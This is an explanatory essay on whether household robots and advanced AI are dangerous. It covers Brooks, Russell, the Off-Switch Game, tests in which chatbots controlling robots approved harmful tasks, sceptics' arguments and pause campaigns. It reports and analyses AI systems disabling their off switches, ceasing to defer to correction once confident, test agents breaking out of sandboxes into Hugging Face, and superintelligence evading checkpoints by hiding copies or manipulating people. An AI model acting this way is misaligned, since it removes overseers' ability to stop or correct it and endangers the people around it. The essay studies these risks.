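Brooks used the Roomba as an example because he thought it had perhaps more will of its own than any other robot in use. Most others repeated the same movements or had a human operator directing them from second to second. A Roomba starts on a schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and detects stairs in time to avoid falling. When its acoustic sensor picks up dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the rattling dies down.

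The Roomba has no category for people. It treats a sleeping child like a chair leg, and its software does not link the people in a house to the dirt on the floor. Brooks points out that even sheep recognise humans as a special kind of thing. Baxter, a factory robot that his later company sold, could stop and back off when it hit somebody, but it could not relate the person in its way to the person who had trained it.

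Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do something, a deep understanding of people, and hands or tools good enough to outmanoeuvre them. He expected each of these to be much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of flight. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. Daniela Rus, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, similarly called AI a powerful tool that is neither good nor bad in itself in *Remarks on AI* (2017).

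People who make this argument often add points that are not in Brooks's essay. The fullest version of the argument is that a household robot does one narrow job, has no goals of its own, has too little strength and battery power to do much harm, stops when someone unplugs it, and has an owner and a maker who are responsible for what it does.

All of this is true of a Roomba. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks says that one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and somebody would have noticed if they tended to attack their owners. Experience with vacuum cleaners cannot establish what AI will be like in thirty years, so it does not support his forecast about the lizard.

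### A robot that only has to fetch the coffee

Stuart Russell agrees with Brooks that films have misled people. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), an article for Scientific American, he calls the idea of machines that spontaneously turn evil "just silly". But he thinks a machine can be dangerous without being evil. In his example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

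Brooks and Russell therefore disagree about what makes a machine dangerous. Brooks looks for an intention to do evil, while Russell thinks any fixed goal can make a machine dangerous if people have specified it badly and the machine pursues it competently enough. Russell's argument is stronger because his example never assumed malice, so the absence of malice cannot refute it.

However, the example assumes that the robot can represent its off switch, work out that pressing it would leave the coffee unfetched, look for ways to prevent this, and carry one out. A Roomba has something like a goal, but its software doesn't connect the button on its lid with the unfinished floor. Its owner is safe because the software lacks these abilities. A maker who adds general knowledge and long-range planning to sell a more useful robot also adds some of them.

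### When a robot has reason to leave its switch alone

Russell's remedy is to give the robot the purpose of realising human values, rather than a fixed goal. The robot would start out unsure what those values were and learn about them from people's choices. Russell and colleagues examined this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016).

In their game, a robot must decide whether to take an action worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has only probabilities for the possible values of U. It can act at once, bypassing the person (for instance by disabling the off switch). It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The person knows U and presses the switch only when U is negative.

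Suppose a robot tidying a study finds a pile of old papers. Throwing them out has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the owner, and a 0.4 probability of being worth −12 because they include something she needs.

| Robot's choice | If the papers are rubbish (0.6) | If she needs them (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |
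| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner's veto removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one, so the robot does better by 4.8 if it leaves the switch alone. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The two terms here are 6 and 4.8, and the gain, Δ, is the smaller one. With a perfectly rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly. When the person presses the switch, the robot learns something about what the person wants. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing and would have no reason to prefer waiting.

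The result depends on the robot's doubt about whether the papers are rubbish. A robot that is certain they are rubbish expects 10 from acting and at most 10 from waiting. If it thinks the owner presses the switch by mistake one time in twenty, waiting is worth only 9.5, and it has a reason to disable the switch.

A robot that is unsure can have reason to defer to its owner even if she sometimes errs. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10.8e, which is better than 1.2 as long as e is below about 44 percent. But if the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the papers are rubbish, it should stop deferring to her once she errs more than about 6 percent of the time. As a robot learns its owner's habits, it has less and less reason to accept correction, which is fine if what it has learned is true, but she most needs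 to be able to stop a robot that is confident and wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a subtler model of error, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that their assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs are typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do whatever form the errors and beliefs take.

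A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A household robot would face this problem daily, since it would work among children, guests and perhaps a grandparent with dementia, and somebody would have to decide whose attempts to switch it off it should obey.

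The game has other limits. If the robot can learn what the person wants in some other way, it may have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A robot that is too unsure of people's wishes also chooses badly, and the resulting loss grows with the number of things it could do. Most importantly, the theorem covers only robots that aim at what is good for the person. If training has given a robot some other goal, uncertainty about human wishes gives it no reason to defer.

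### Strength, batteries and the off button

A robot vacuum cleaner is light and stays on the floor, but a humanoid that can lift someone out of bed is also strong enough to hurt them. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks explains that walking humanoids balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into stiff legs. He warns that if the robot falls, its legs can swing out with that energy and hit whoever is nearby.

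A full-size humanoid robot is much more dangerous than a half-size one, though people who have stood next to the smaller kind may not realize it. Doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by 2³ = 8, and with it the energy needed to move the robot at the same speed. The larger robot also falls from twice the height, so its fall releases about sixteen times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and few kitchens have that much room. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that without new kinds of mechanical design, walking humanoids will still be too dangerous to work close to people in 2036. Wheels avoid part of the problem, and he expects manufacturers to adopt them while still calling the machines humanoids.

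ISO 13482, an international standard first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servants. Manufacturers who follow it must identify and reduce hazards such as collisions and loss of balance, as makers of other machinery do. Brooks doubts that today's walking humanoids could be certified to share a space with people.

The battery is less of a safeguard than it seems. It limits how long a robot can work, but a robot can crush a hand in a second, and many robots return to the charger on their own. The battery also has no effect on a model running on a remote server.

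A vacuum cleaner is safe once it is switched off, but a legged robot that loses power on the stairs falls, and one that is lifting an old man out of the bath may drop him. The makers of such robots therefore have to design a safe way of stopping, and the person in trouble has to be able to reach the button. A robot that can cause these accidents is still not capable of taking over society. Russell scorns people who say we can just switch the machines off, as though the machines would never think of that, but he is talking about superintelligence, and a robot that loads the dishwasher is nowhere near that.

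### Is a humanoid still an appliance?

In August 2026, Live Science's *Have your say* described several household humanoids that people could buy or hire. Tau Robotics of San Francisco was hiring out robots to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish for $30 an hour, in a trial open to 1,000 homes. The Chinese firm UniX AI had announced deliveries of a wheeled humanoid that could make beds, clean toilets and fry an egg. 1X's 1.7-metre-tall Neo Gamma, which could fold shirts and answer the door, cost about $20,000.

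Brooks calls much of this "humanoid theater". In his 2026 review, he says that the homes in the videos are film sets with wide, clear floors and nobody walking about, and that no laboratory has shown a robot that can get around almost any real American home. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he had warned against inferring general ability from one impressive performance. This is a good reason to discount the videos. It also suggests that some of these robots are harmless mainly because they aren't yet very good at anything, and their makers are working hard to improve them.

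Software for household and menial robots has already moved away from the Roomba's. By 2024, many people were trying to give robots the broad knowledge of a system like IBM's Watson. Brooks had written in 2014 that nobody was really trying to do this for a Roomba or a Baxter, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. One method, SayCan, starts with a list of actions a robot can perform, such as finding an apple or going to the table, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each is to advance the task. The robotics company Figure, working with OpenAI, showed a robot that handed over an apple when someone asked for something to eat, and then explained its choice.

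A robot of this kind no longer does one narrow job, because its owner can ask it for anything. Brooks admits he did not foresee that language models would be the next big thing in AI. His position is more cautious than telling everyone to relax, since he now expects developers to keep the models "boxed in" with mechanisms, most of which nobody has invented yet.

The danger from a robot depends as much on the network it relies on as on the model that runs it. A vacuum cleaner that breaks down inconveniences one household, but thousands of robots that share the same software and control room can fail together. Waymo's driverless taxis did so on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Brooks describes how they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe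 to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests piled up faster than the staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city. Waymo then announced an update for the whole fleet. A company that runs a fleet of humanoid robots from a control room could have the same problem, and one mistaken update could reach every home that has one of its robots.

Remote operators are common in robotics. Brooks says delivery robots need at least three people for each delivery, including someone who can take over remotely, and Live Science warns that some household humanoids are less independent than they look. A human operator may notice a danger that the model misses, but may also be able to see into private rooms such as the bedroom.

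Robot vacuum cleaners have already harmed people in their homes. In 2020, test versions of a Roomba photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet, and contract workers labelling the pictures shared some of them in online groups. The people photographed had agreed to take part in the testing, but presumably not to having their pictures shared this way. In 2024, hackers took control of robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racial slurs at the owners through the speakers. These machines had no goals of their own, and their physical weakness did not prevent the harm, which came through a camera and a loudspeaker.

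All of these features are avoidable. Brooks's current company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. Nobody operates the robots remotely, and any worker can grab one and redirect it. A household humanoid built on the same principle, with a fixed list of chores and no way for strangers to control it, would be much more like an appliance.

### Robots that accept bad instructions

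A robot without goals of its own can still carry out someone else's. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots would approve harmful requests if they controlled a robot. They told four chatbots available in December 2023 to imagine having arms, an accurate description of the scene and a way to talk to people. They gave the chatbots 31 harmful tasks, mixed with ordinary ones such as making coffee and washing dishes. The chatbots rated how difficult each task would be and, in one of the test's two versions, also said whether it was acceptable.

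| Failures | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | HuggingChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful tasks rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

All four chatbots approved a request to move someone's mobility aid out of reach without permission, which could leave a wheelchair user stranded. They all rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to take pictures of a shower room every 15 minutes. They seemed to recognise the name of an offence more reliably than a description of it, and someone who wants help with an offence is unlikely to name it.

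Azeem and colleagues also tested two language models for discrimination. When GPT-3.5 had to choose whom to ask to cook dinner, it gave non-disabled people a probability that was on average 0.67 higher than it gave disabled people, even where the disability had nothing to do with cooking. A robot that used the model in this way could treat people unfairly every day without injuring anyone.

Azeem and colleagues count a system as unsafe if it fails a single task, just as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in early tests. That rule is sensible for a machine that will take any order from anybody, but it does not measure how often such a robot would hurt someone. They ran each version of the test once, using text and no physical robot, and developers have since replaced the chatbots many times. Some tasks were also ambiguous. One instruction, to show somebody a photo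 and say that everything will be safe if they hand over $200, sounds like blackmail in an office but could be an ordinary sale in an art gallery. Even so, the study shows that a model can approve real cruelty without having any purpose of its own. The simple precaution of asking whether a task was acceptable, as well as how difficult it was, cut the share of wrong decisions from about a fifth to about an eighth, but every chatbot still failed.

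### Who answers for the robot

If a chatbot approves the removal of a wheelchair and a robot carries it out, the victim needs someone to hold responsible. Appliance makers have good reasons to prevent harm. Russell himself says the whole domestic robot industry would go out of business if one badly designed robot cooked the family cat because it accounted for the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

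He may be exaggerating, but something similar happened to Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. One of its cars dragged a person who had just been hit by another vehicle, and Brooks says the company was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024, while its competitor Waymo kept operating. Cruise was held accountable, but only after someone had been hurt in public.

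It works less well when several companies are involved or when the harm is hidden, as with a copied photograph or a robot that routinely passes over disabled people. Azeem and colleagues cite research which found that people who develop AI models and people who build applications tend to leave fairness to each other. A humanoid could add a network operator and a remote worker to that chain. And an owner who uses a robot to spy on or intimidate a partner is not a safeguard for that partner. Laws can make somebody responsible in each of these cases, but calling the robot a tool does not settle who it should be.

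### How far the argument reaches

The argument is convincing about vacuum cleaners, and a carefully designed, limited humanoid could meet most of its conditions. Brooks goes much further in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), where he includes an AI with values different from ours that might try to destroy us among the things "that are not going to happen". He may be right, but the Roomba's safety record cannot show that he is. Carlsmith's argument about an AI takeover begins with systems that make long plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. Roombas do neither, so 55 million of them are no test of what such systems would do.

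The possibility that a far more capable AI system might be dangerous is not a reason to fear a robot vacuum cleaner. A system that threatened humanity would gain very little by controlling a machine that can't climb stairs. Banning such machines would barely change the probability of a disaster, so a ban would not be worth even a modest sacrifice, however large the disaster. The sensible precautions for household robots are the ordinary ones: secure software, a safe way to stop, and limits on what the camera records.

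Displacement is harder to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that machines do what their owners ask and do it more cheaply than people, which is what defenders of menial robots promise. A cleaning robot could satisfy every premise of Brooks's argument and still put a cleaner out of work. A better off switch would not prevent this, because nobody would have a reason to use it.

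## The argument that the fear of advanced AI is itself mistaken

Some sceptics claim that people have no reason to fear even AI systems as capable as humans. Their reasons differ, so an answer to one sceptic may not answer the others. Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he hopes for human-level AI within five to ten years. He thinks engineers can make it safe by design. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take decades to transform society. Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorems, doubts that machines could improve themselves fast enough to leave people far behind. Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

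### Intelligence without a wish to rule

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his account, natural selection produced history's despots and serial killers by shaping the testosterone-sensitive circuits of one species of primate, and nothing similar has shaped computers.

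LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), using other intelligent animals as examples. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. In both species, it is the males who fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that a drive for dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never had to survive natural selection.

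This refutes the fear that AI will turn on people out of pride or resentment, like a film villain. It is much weaker against the argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an AI being malicious or having a survival instinct. Pinker's premise that goals are separate from intelligence is close to one of Bostrom's own theses. Commenters in a forum discussion, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew about instrumental convergence.

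Pinker has an answer to part of it. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints a passage in which he considers a machine that makes paperclips and is oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips. He calls such a machine "artificially stupid", and says no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. This is a better argument than the one about testosterone. Developers do train their systems to balance many aims, and Thorstad's point that an agent with several goals may forgo power also supports Pinker.

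But a system can understand human wishes and still override them. Carlsmith's chess program could learn what people value and still play to lose. Pinker's claim that nobody would empower such a system is also a prediction about companies and governments, which would have to notice the fault in time. He expected them to, because people had already used common sense to make food processors and table saws safe.

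In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He meant this as reassurance, since better engineering could have prevented the break-in. If he is right, the incident is not evidence that the agents sought power. But it casts doubt on common sense as a safeguard, and a machine that does damage while carrying out its assigned task is what Russell warned about with his coffee robot.

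LeCun and Zador concede that, at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight World War III under human command. People could therefore still use machines to destroy themselves, even if the machines had no ambition at all.

### A normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out a different kind of scepticism in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous change. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both utopians and pessimists do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeated that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

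Their argument depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan groups these steps into four stages, using software as the example. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, people adapt to what is now possible, which might mean using software tailored to each person. Progress at the first stage does not guarantee progress at the others. A model that reads X-rays well in a laboratory still needs a product built around it, a regulator's approval, an insurer, doctors who trust it and a hospital willing to reorganise its work.

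In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said that there are so many bottlenecks that AI's big effects, good and bad, will take decades. Mounk recalled that in 2017 someone who is now famous in Silicon Valley told him robots would be building skyscrapers on a green field outside the window in eighteen months, but nine years later California still had a housing crisis.

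If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people have time to find and correct problems, and they can do so when a bank, a hospital or an army decides what an AI system may do. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* quotes their principle that the risks, like the benefits, arise from deploying AI rather than developing it.

That principle is too strong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so they did harm before customers had adopted them. Slow adoption protects people from effects that depend on adoption, such as job losses, but a system that has an internet connection and can break into computers can do damage from inside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was a security failure with ordinary remedies. Perhaps it was, but those remedies have to be applied during development.

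*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, agrees that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Electric power also spread slowly, but electric motors could not devise ways to bypass their fuses. Evidence about how fast a technology spreads cannot settle whether it can act against the people using it.

Slow adoption would not stop displacement either, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to be gradual anyway. Forty years of bottlenecks would help considerably by giving voters longer to notice the displacement, but would not reverse it. Narayanan does not claim otherwise. He told Mounk that threats to humanity's existence are valid concerns and that he is glad people are researching them. His thesis is a reason to expect that people will have time to respond, though they could still waste it.

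### Could machines improve themselves without limit?

Good's intelligence explosion would remove that time, because AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before institutions could respond. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth rate that an explosion would need.

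Even exponential growth is too slow for most versions of the idea. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and doubling every two years would still take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Curves like this have misled people before. A well-known 1960 paper fitted one to world population and found that, if the trend continued, the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

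Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives further reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Bottlenecks also limit how much a process with many parts can speed up. If engineers made nine tenths of a computation instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole would run only ten times faster. Physics limits how much smaller transistors can get, since the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

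His last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on a leading chip went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power had brought roughly linear gains. (The chess figures flatter his case a little. Players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A straight line on that scale is a fast-growing advantage over the board.)

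How far AI systems could advance by designing their successors depends heavily on whether returns diminish. Suppose an AI system designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, on some suitable scale. If every later generation also gains 10 percent, capability passes a thousand times its starting level after 73 generations. If each gain is only nine tenths as large as the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), capability never reaches even 2.7 times its starting level. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the optimistic assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argues that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the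 earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed what he did.

Bostrom expresses the dispute as a fraction:

Rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

The rate of improvement is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort going into improvement, divided by recalcitrance, the amount of that effort the next unit of improvement requires. Thorstad's fishing argument concerns recalcitrance. The reply in defence of an intelligence explosion is that AI could increase optimisation power much faster. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving on schedule because the industry kept adding people and money. A company cannot train a million engineers in a month, but it could copy a capable AI researcher as many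 times as its computers allowed. The supply of computers would then limit the number of copies, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, because much of that work is programming, which language models now do very well. This feedback loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. If programming takes half of a research team's time, an AI system that did all of it instantly would at most double the team's speed. People still decide what the research is for and supply the machines it runs on. Evidence against Thorstad would have to show that each generation of AI made the next improvement at least as large and as quick as the last, with no increase in human effort or computing power to explain it. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor a single impressive discovery can show this.

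Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion is strong, but it gives less reassurance about AI than it may seem to. He accepts that diminishing returns may do little to slow progress that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond the present level, and Carlsmith's premises about a takeover do not require machines a thousand times more intelligent than people.

### Does talk of extinction distract people or help the companies?

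Amber Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI in September 2026, as he thinks they have about once a year since 2023. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan said that superintelligence was a science-fiction term, harmless as an occasional topic but very harmful as the dominant one. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also accuse some of the people who warn about AI of self-interest, because they invest heavily in it. Meanwhile, on this view, companies keep invading privacy and selling biased software with too little scrutiny.

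In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

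The experiments are good evidence against the idea that fearing one thing makes a person fear others less. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that they are weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can report being very worried about everything without giving anything up, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others, and a foundation that funds one cause has less money for the rest.

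Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs that worry about extinction had distracted institutions from AI's present harms, and found few. Investment in generative AI did soar, but the popularity of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Technology executives have a large say in policy, but so do tobacco and energy executives, who usually play down risks. In 2024 California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and some of the evidence comes from a single blog post. The evidence also shows only that governments and companies did something about present harms, and they might have done more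 without the distraction. The critics could complete their argument by producing a case in which extinction risk received money, staff or legislative time that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

Experts also appear to be concerned about the present. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most over the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1) and AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.6). Some of these concerns overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts would handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse.

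People who claim that extinction talk serves the companies make the argument in ways that are hard to reconcile. In TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, a Polish report, LeCun tells people not to listen to chief executives, because they gain by stressing the power of what they sell. But he told Forlini that the same executives' warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true if a warning impresses investors and frightens everyone else. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun also fears that large companies will shape the rules to keep out new competitors. The concern is reasonable, though LeCun now chairs a new competitor. Motives are a reason to check the claims of both those who warn and those who reassure, but they have no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off.

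### Could people simply stop in time?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two more common arguments. One is that people would pass many checkpoints on the way to disaster and could stop at any of them. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof Doomsday Computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that a machine was trying to exterminate them, and then turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious users.

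Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence are nearly worthless, because it could hide copies of itself, manipulate people or break into whatever systems it needed. Much of this follows from how they define superintelligence, since a system that greatly outperforms people at persuasion, planning and everything else will get past checkpoints by assumption. Checkpoints might stop a less capable system, and the argument for them is more plausible in that case than Swoboda and colleagues allow.

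They think the argument is more promising when it rests on the decision whether to build such a system. To complete that version, its defenders would have to show that developers can recognise a dangerous system before finishing it, and that all of them would then hold back. New abilities have often surprised developers of large models, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

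The other argument is that the danger lies in human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor oversight, so correcting those would make it unnecessary to study machine takeovers. LeCun argues along these lines in his remarks about leaky sandboxes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that better human conduct would remove many risks. But if every disaster can be traced back to some human failing, the argument is trivially true and gives no guidance. Its proponents would need to specify which failings matter, and finding out which ones could let a powerful system escape control requires studying how a system might escape.

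### How the sceptics' forecasts have fared

Pinker made some of the boldest forecasts, and several have failed. In 2015 he wrote that the sustained economic motivation to build machines that match the human mind would probably never appear. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, and Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to pursue a new route to human-level AI. Pinker also called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", but it has been fast since then. He expected people to be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage", yet the agents that reached Hugging Face did so without human intervention.

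LeCun still maintains that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence without a new approach, but he now makes exceptions. The Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions are large, particularly because AI systems are themselves software.

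Other forecasts have not been proven wrong so far. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and robots are not building skyscrapers in California. In June 2026, LeCun predicted that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", which cannot be proven wrong before 2027. Whether he is right to doubt language models will remain an open question until someone builds a human-level system, by his approach or another.

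The failures damage some of the arguments more than others. Pinker's assurance that there was "a long time to plan" depended on slow progress, so it has largely lost its force. His point that intelligence is not the same as ambition doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about adoption, and they warned readers who found it more convincing after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model would not refute the thesis, but a rapid reorganisation of hospitals, courts and factories around AI would.

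## What opponents of further development demand, and the case against stopping

Since 2023, people who want AI development slowed or stopped have gone from signing open letters to staging protests, campaigning in elections and promoting a bill in the US Congress. Their demands have become stricter, but no government has agreed to halt development.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to step in if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The laboratories kept training, and Musk started his own AI company that year. The letter asked developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, but it did not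 say what should happen if six months proved too short.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy to do because it didn't commit them to any particular action. That November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England acknowledged that the most advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm, but did not agree to slow development.

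The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The prohibition would not apply to most AI, including household robots, but it could last indefinitely. The statement does not specify how broad the consensus has to be or who would measure it. The first condition is far from being met, since LeCun is confident that engineers can make advanced AI safe and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone.

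### Protesters and neighbours

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems until developers know how to make them safe. It organises lawful protests and lobbies politicians. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Neither group has achieved its goal.

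Campaigns against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have a much wider following. Their supporters worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and often have no view about extinction. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) cites an analysis that found power costs rose by up to 267 percent over five years in some areas with many data centres. A council can refuse a site without waiting for a treaty, though the project may move elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data centre, and its developer then pursued the project outside the city limits with a cooling system that would use less water.

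Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which went to the Senate's commerce committee. According to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect consumers from higher bills, address job losses and provide for federal oversight of AI, among other things. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that a moratorium would slow critical services and destroy hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs.

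People with different fears can support a bill like this. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the bill with Sanders, spoke about surveillance, layoffs and sexual deepfakes of women and children. Sanders worried that young people would befriend chatbots and grow lonelier. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Musk saying that AI and robots will replace all jobs and that developing AI is like "summoning the demon". Sanders and Bannon, who agree on little else, have both opposed data centres, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes.

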